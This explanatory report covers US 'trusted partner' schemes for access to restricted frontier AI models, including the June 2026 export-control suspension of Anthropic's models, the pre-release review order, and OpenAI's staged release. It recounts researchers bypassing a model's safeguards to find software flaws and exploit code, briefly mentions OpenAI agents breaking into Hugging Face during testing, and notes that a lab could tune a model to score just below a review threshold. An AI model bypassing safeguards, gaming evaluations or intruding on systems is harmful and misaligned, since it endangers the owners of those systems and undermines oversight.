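# Trusted-partner schemes for allied access to frontier AI, and their effect on competition between AI developers

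## What a trusted partner is, and who can grant or cut off access to a model

A trusted-partner scheme gives chosen users access to an AI model that the public cannot use, or cannot use yet. Heads of government took up the idea in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to keep both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, France, representatives of some US allies discussed restoring access for select "trusted partners" with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. These partners could be countries or companies, as Reuters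 reported in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

The phrase "trusted partner" covers several separate arrangements with different people in charge, and there is no treaty or single list that unites them. President Trump used it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for users who get early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a 26 June letter to Anthropic in which Lutnick used it for a list of organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI used it for the small group that got a preview of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, as described in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto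 Licensing System*. Nobody has published a rule that gives a company on one of these lists a place on another.

### Partners receive, suppliers sell

News coverage of these schemes often confuses trusted partners with trusted suppliers. A trusted partner is a company, public body or country that may use a restricted model before the general public, or instead of it. A trusted supplier is a developer or vendor that a government has approved to sell AI to it or to its allies. The concern with a partner is that it might misuse the model or let someone else get access to it. Buyers dealing with a supplier want to know whether the product is safe to depend on and whether they could suddenly lose access to it.

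The two roles are easy to confuse because the same firms can hold both. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its restricted cyber models, and their cloud platforms also sell Fable 5 to other customers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could choose trusted partners for a highly sensitive model even though part of its own government did not consider it a trusted supplier. The Pentagon has labelled it a supply-chain risk and federal agencies have been ordered to stop using its technology, while officials elsewhere in the government were telling banks to use its models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

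The US government decides whether a French bank may use an American model, while the French government decides whether it wants French banks to rely on an American vendor. A cut-off like that of 12 June bears on both decisions, because a vendor whose government can stop its service in an evening is a worse supplier, however good its product.

### Chips, weights and hosted access

A state or a company can restrict AI at three points, and it is not the same hand that rests on each.

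Chips are the most familiar means of control. Labs (the companies that develop frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time) need huge numbers of advanced processors, and the exporting state decides who may buy them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes that decision. Its rule of 19 November 2026 covers even chips that nobody ships to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed places. Chip controls affect who can build or host a model, but they do not settle who may use a finished one.

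Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking the lab, so labs guard the weights of their best models closely. The law is clearer here than elsewhere because handing over weights closely resembles handing over a product. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is probably a release of technology. Yet the United States no longer has a standing export category for weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the category. The question of restricting access hardly arises for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because, as Reddie notes, nobody can practically contain the copies after publication.

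Most users have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's computers and never receive the weights. The lab can close one account or the whole service. The exporting state cannot do that itself, but it can order the lab to. In June the Commerce Department did so with an is-informed letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. It is doubtful whether answering a prompt counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that a user of Fable never sees the weights or the code. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied without waiting for a court to rule.

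The importing state has the least power over access of the three. It can refuse a foreign model or keep it out of public offices, but it cannot make a foreign lab provide one. In June the European Union was still seeking access to Mythos just to study how the model might affect it, according to the Jerusalem Post report.

### Why hosted access is the quickest to cut

A government that wants to take back chips has to find them first. Taking back a model's weights would require finding every copy, and it is usually too late for that. Access to a hosted model is easier to cut off, because every request already passes through the systems of one company, which can block it.

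Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Lutnick sent the letter in the evening and both models were off worldwide by midnight. The November chip rule, by contrast, gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence.

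The R Street Institute argues instead that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors can trace by serial number. That seems right for software that people can copy, but wrong for a model that runs on its provider's servers, because those servers are a very good chokepoint.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Restoring access is easier because a lab knows which organisations hold accounts with it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June named organisations and covered their foreign employees, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. Trusted-partner schemes for hosted models are practical for the same reason, since a lab can switch on access for one named customer at a time.

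### Why models that find software flaws came to be rationed

The scarcity of access started with one skill, finding and exploiting mistakes in software that let an outsider break in. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that Mythos 5 could do this better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human security experts. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the US government evidently took the skill seriously.

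Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw in the software and show that it is real, often by writing code that exploits it. An attacker needs only these two steps, but a defender must also write a fix and get it onto every machine that runs the software. If both sides get the model at the same time, the attacker can finish while the defender is still distributing patches, which some hospitals and water companies take a long time to install.

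A partner-only period therefore gives the people who maintain important software a head start, because they can use the model while the public cannot. Before the June order, Anthropic had shared Mythos with organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, communications, power and water bodies, so that they could scan their own systems. Security experts worried most about banks, because they thought a model like Mythos could expose banks' technology to much stronger attacks. Executive Order 14409 likewise directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

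Access can also be rationed by task instead of by user. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous, and released Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small number of Glasswing partners. A classifier cannot determine the motive behind a request such as "Find the vulnerabilities in this code", which a bank's security team and a thief could word identically. Anthropic classes such requests as ambiguous and blocks them, and it deliberately blocks many harmless ones too. A defender who needs that function therefore has to become a partner, which is a large part of why partner status is valuable.

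All of this depends on the restricted model being well ahead of what an attacker can get elsewhere, and the June dispute gives some reason to doubt that it is. The government acted on a report in which Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The result also covers only a handful of flaws that Fable found, and doesn't show how far ahead Mythos was on harder ones. It is therefore a much stronger argument against the recall of Fable than against the rationing of Mythos.

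At first the labs decided who got access. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. By early May 2026, a month before any executive order on the subject, the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to widen access to Mythos (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could have the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews).

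### The bodies involved and the arrangements compared

A few institutions recur in what follows.

- The Commerce Department runs US export controls through BIS. BIS does not always write its own rules: by its own statement, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November one.
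- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US electronic intelligence service. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director is the White House's cyber policy office. The NSA director has to consult its head before designating a model.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models before and after release under agreements with labs, as described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
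- The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government, and helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.
- The G7 is a forum of seven wealthy democracies. It has no models to hand out, so anything its leaders agree on needs Washington and the labs to carry it out.

A user may need approval from more than one party, such as the developer and a government. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners abroad long before the export controls ended on 30 June. On that day, however, it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to restore access for the partners abroad.

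How users get this approval is often secret. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the executive order gives no criteria for choosing partners. The framework meant to fill in the details was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it even lets labs share models with foreign governments. The rules for chips, by contrast, are public.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can qualify | What they get | Are the criteria public? |
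|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' own programmes, such as Glasswing | The lab, increasingly with the US government | Organisations that defend important software and systems | A restricted model for defensive work | Left to each lab |
| US review before release | The NSA director for models; the lab and the government together for partners | Unclear, above all for foreign governments | Use of a covered model before the public, after a government look of up to 30 days | No |
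| Exemptions from an export-control letter | The Commerce Department | Organisations that the department names | Use of the model without an export licence | No |
| G7 proposal | Not settled | Countries or companies | Access to advanced US models | None agreed at Evian |
| Access for foreign safety testers | The lab; how far Washington can object is unclear | Government testing bodies, such as the UK institute | Access for testing before release | No common rule |
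| Country groups for chips | BIS | Countries, and companies by location of headquarters | Chips, with or without a licence | Yes, in the export regulations |
| Export packages | The Commerce Department with other agencies | Groups of US companies selling chips, data centres, models and applications together | US government support for the sale | Yes, in a public call for proposals |
| Government procurement | The buying government | AI suppliers | Permission to sell to public bodies | Varies by country |

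## The US review before release, and how trusted partners are chosen

According to The Information, Anthropic began choosing its own early users in April 2026, when it shared Mythos with Project Glasswing's partners but not with the public. Quartz (2026) described the partners as a curated group focused on cybersecurity, and noted that large corporate customers often got a lab's best models early. OpenAI set up a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cyber model.

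OpenAI also ran a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which sorted users into levels. Claw Times, a news site, described three. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Users whom OpenAI had verified as defenders got the same model with safeguards better fitted to their work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. The top level was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive, for people who secure critical infrastructure. They could use it for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to see whether the attack works. Levels like these probably suit small firms better than a members' list, since a firm can start at the bottom and show what it does, although OpenAI still decided who counted as a defender.

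By early May, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos. Officials had also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a review of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see each model before release but have no power to block it. The president signed roughly this arrangement four weeks later.

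### The testing agreements that came before the order

The government could already examine unreleased models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI was founded as the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration and made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older two, Axios reported.

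These agreements let CAISI evaluate a model and do research on it, but they are not a means of choosing customers. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and that not every frontier developer had an agreement.

Executive Order 14409 added a second, classified layer of evaluation to the existing testing and assigned it to the security agencies. The Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to build the new review. The Commerce Department, which had done the testing until then, got a consulting role. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients,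 advised developers to work out how the new review would fit with their CAISI agreements and what it might add to them.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The review starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before designating one, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab has no right to see how its own model scored.

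Next, the lab can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered, though the order does not require it to.

If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the lab's trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. This period comes before the lab plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The word "other" means that the government is itself a trusted partner. It gets access first, followed by the remaining partners and then the public. The order sets no length for the partner-only period, so a lab that went through every stage could wait a good deal longer than 30 days before selling its model to everyone.

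The lab and the government also choose the partners together during this process. Under the order, early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order has no rule for cases where the lab wants to include a customer and the government does not.

The section ends with a clause that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. On the day of signing, WilmerHale read it to mean that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates, which is right as a reading of section 3 alone. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

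Section 5 contains the usual language that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A prospective partner, such as a bank, therefore cannot sue under the order if it fails to get early access.

The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the voluntary scheme could fail: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Labs that take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. WilmerHale expected careful negotiation over what labs share, whether that includes model weights, and whether infrastructure operators receive it as well as agencies.

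### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the rules for it existed. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month when the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked it to hold back the general release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

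On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say the government had over which companies got access. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the companies' participation. The memo is probably the better guide, since Altman was explaining to his own employees why their launch was limited.

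OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the model to which the government restricted access, to be below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot cover every way in which people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Still, officials were willing to insist on a partner-only period well before a model reached the highest risk level set by its developer.

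OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders it was supposed to help. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day, after 13 days of partner-only access. Altman was more positive afterwards, calling it "a very productive process" on CNBC, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

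The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI's cooperation was not voluntary, because the company had just watched the Commerce Department take Anthropic's models off the market. In its view, the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which amounts to licensing under another name. The timing supports only part of this argument. OpenAI was working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain why it started cooperating. But OpenAI had thought only that it might have to stagger the release, not that the government would approve each customer. The example of Anthropic may well explain why it accepted this.

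### Gold Eagle and the July reports about who decides

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. When many organisations use powerful models to scan the same widely used software, they find the same flaws repeatedly, and nobody knows which to fix first. Gold Eagle therefore coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, ranks the repairs and distributes the patches. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University helped build the platform that receives reports, and a senior official said that closed models including Mythos would do some of the searching, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

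For many organisations this could be worth more than partner status. A water company with a two-person IT department has little use for Mythos. It needs the patch, which Gold Eagle could in principle deliver without giving the company access to the model.

CNBC reported in July, days after the launch, that officials were dictating access. Its source said Gold Eagle would become the body that decides which partners may join a lab's rollout. The labs' existing lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would also need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Quartz reported that a White House official denied this and said decisions on the "timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

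The published documents don't support what CNBC's source said about Gold Eagle. The announcement by the White House (2026) covers only finding and fixing flaws, and doesn't mention approving access to models. The order deals with the clearinghouse in section 2 and the choice of partners separately, in section 3. The link is still plausible, because an office that collects reports of flaws will soon learn which companies maintain the most exposed software, and those are the companies one would want as partners.

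The official's denial is harder to accept in full, given what Altman told his staff three weeks earlier. Both statements can be true only in the narrow sense that an official can still say the lab made the decision, even if the lab agreed to clear each customer with the government first.

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the announcement did not settle which labs would supply models, which software makers would take part, or which infrastructure operators would see the findings. The announcement also left open how long participants could keep a flaw to themselves before everyone else was told. Funding is uncertain too, as the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

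### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. By September the companies that had seen the text were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework's lack of public incident reporting.

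The public therefore knows about the framework only from people who were present or heard from someone who was. Their accounts agree on the main points. A covered model is closed (its developer does not publish the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling the industry "you know what I mean".

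"State-of-the-art" is a looser standard than the order's, and a different kind of test. The order relies on a threshold of cyber capability, while "state-of-the-art" depends on what other developers have released. A model that would have counted in August might not count the following spring, even though it could do just as much damage. If officials apply the phrase strictly, a lab a few months behind the leaders could avoid review for a model as capable as one that was reviewed earlier. In early August, Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's contents reported that sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it.

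Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so a lab has no single office to deal with.

The framework also limits employees' access to the model while the government has it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the lab's own employees. If so, this limit may burden labs more than any other part of the scheme, because they use their unreleased models for their own research and coding. It would also address the risks of using a model inside a company before its release, which other proposals have tended to miss. Several accidents in 2026 happened this way. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging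 Face during testing, and an unreleased model was partly responsible. The framework has no procedure for telling the public about such incidents.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models. It explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

A practical reason for the exemption is that the review works by controlling who gets hosted access and when, which is pointless for weights that anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a scheme for cooperation before release was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose makers have no wish to please Washington. But this does not explain why an American developer should skip the review before it publishes its weights, when a review would matter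 most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a more political explanation, that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than competition from China.

The exemption spares open-weight developers a delay, which helps those trying to catch up. But some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Others worried that customers would come to prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them.

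### How a company or a foreign government qualifies

No public rule sets out how a company becomes a trusted partner. The order's two purposes, and its instruction to help small hospitals, banks and utilities get cyber tools, are clues to what officials want, but a hospital cannot use them as criteria in an application.

For the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the government names of customers, and the government agreed to about 20. A company's most likely route to selection is therefore through a lab. A company has a reasonable chance if it already buys from OpenAI or Anthropic and does security work that protects many others. A community bank fits the purposes of the order at least as well, but labs are unlikely to think of it first. Selection probably still favors large customers, since they did well when the labs alone were choosing and the labs still seem to propose the names. This is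 an inference from one release, which took place before the framework was finished, and officials may have changed the procedure since.

Companies badly want trusted-partner status. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". By then OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's own highest level of cyber risk. Sources told Axios that basic questions about the review were still unanswered, including how a developer should approach the government and who gets to see the models.

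Outsiders don't know how many partners there are, who they are, how long the status lasts, or what would make a company lose it. It is also unclear whether a rejected company is told why.

Foreign governments are in a worse position because they don't know whether the scheme is open to them at all. The order neither includes nor excludes them. Its goal of protecting critical infrastructure is not limited to American infrastructure, and Anthropic had admitted foreign organisations to Glasswing when it could choose for itself. But the bodies that the order names as deserving help are all domestic, and the agencies in charge exist to protect the United States. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Conner was still asking the question in October. An ally may get access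 by negotiating for it, but it has no rule to cite if the United States refuses.

### The case for secrecy and the complaint about it

Keeping parts of this scheme secret has a decent security rationale. A lab that knew the tests and the threshold could train a model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service that read the tests and the threshold would learn which abilities the NSA worries about and which ones it isn't testing for. The partners' names are also sensitive, since a thief could reach the model through a partner's account. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding model details and threat data would be a target, which is a reason not to describe how the government stores that information.

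Officials have hardly made this argument in public. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not establish whether officials withheld the framework for national security reasons or to avoid comments from outside experts.

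The argument for secrecy covers only the tests, the threshold, the storage and perhaps the names. It doesn't justify hiding which kinds of organisation can be partners, how long decisions take, or who hears appeals. The Commerce Department publishes its rules on chips even though it knows China reads them.

The complaints have come from people who usually disagree. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for less regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that people can see and question them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right has asked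 for the framework's text.

The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could play favourites, for example by giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election and withholding it from the other's. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened. But when the list of partners and the criteria for choosing them are secret, favouritism would be hard for outsiders to detect or for honest officials to disprove.

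Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued to obtain the framework at the start of September, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon released 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

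## Export controls used to withdraw a model from foreign users

The Commerce Department used export control law to take Fable 5 off the market, and no customer anywhere could use the model for 18 days in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 does not let officials withdraw a model.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Less than three months earlier, it had considered a model of this class too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable was the version it considered safe for everyone. Anthropic said the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden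 abilities. In a Reuters story reposted by the security news site teiss, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards far enough for it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, whose finding led to every customer losing access to the model, is a major investor in Anthropic, sells it computing power and belongs to Project Glasswing. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the finder a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government.

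At 5:21 on Friday evening, Washington time, Anthropic received Lutnick's letter. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," he wrote. The requirement applied before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story reposted by News Times (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, by the count in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit against the order, so it is not a neutral observer.)

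Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Asking for passports at sign-up would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies had built the models into their own software. A request from a hospital's coding tool, for example, arrives under the hospital's account, so Anthropic may not know whether an American or a Canadian typed it.

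### What the government and the company say happened

Sacks described the order as a last resort. He said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix it or pull the model because the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

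Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. On 12 June it said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws involved were minor and already known. It later found that every other model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, could produce the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

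These accounts disagree about how bad the bypass was and whether anyone asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials first raised a concern, whether they asked for a voluntary pause, and whether Anthropic got the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

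The government's technical case is also hard to follow. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to the testers at CAISI, S&P Global reported. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. Strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, and the only source here for CAISI's opinion is Anthropic, which that opinion favours.

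Some officials also worried that the South Korean telecommunications company that had received Mythos as a partner was too close to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributed the order to concern that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) cautions that this account rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

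The appropriate response depends on which worry came first. A flaw in Fable's safeguards is a reason to repair Fable, while an unreliable partner is a reason to end that partner's access to Mythos. Barring all foreign users from both models doesn't suit either problem well.

Some people suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also cites reporting that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But two weeks later officials held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that they were singling out Anthropic. Still, OpenAI received a request before its model launched, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after its launch.

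### From a ban to a list, and then to a promise

On Friday 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to the organisations named in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that there were more than 100 organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies.

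The letter did not mention Fable, so Fable stayed unavailable, and Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. A government that doubts the safeguards will prefer users it can identify, and Mythos had a short list of known users, whereas Fable had hundreds of millions of unknown ones.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. He wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. In his letter, Lutnick listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

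- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be told;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also offered staff to work beside government testers, computing power for government research, advance copies of its threat reports, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It promised to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all labs.

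Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. If Anthropic's tests were right, the change made Fable less useful in order to block something Haiku would still do.

### The two legal grounds

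BIS has sent is-informed letters for years. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS usually tells an American chip or equipment maker privately that it needs a licence to sell to particular Chinese customers, and that a broader public rule often follows. The letters take effect at once, without the public comment period of ordinary rulemaking. The letter to Anthropic was the first to control access to an AI model and the first to shut out all foreigners.

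Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

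The four House members asked whether the department had followed the procedure in section 4817, which they read as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before officials can treat a model as an emerging technology. When Kessler testified that no interagency review was needed, he was comparing is-informed letters with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That may be a good answer under section 744.22, but it doesn't address the procedure in section 4817.

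Even if it followed the correct procedure, the government would have to show that a model is something export law controls, that letting a foreigner use it over the internet is an export, and that a rule about military intelligence can cover all foreigners.

### Is a model "technology"?

In export law, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item. The drawings for a missile part are technology because nobody can make the part without them. A model would therefore count as technology only if it were needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one in his letter.

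The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models". Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, so it was not written with chatbots in mind. The firm also says this would be the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

A control on weights would be easier to defend, but it would miss nearly everyone the order was aimed at, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of them were the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Lutnick evidently came to see this, since he exempted them on 26 June.

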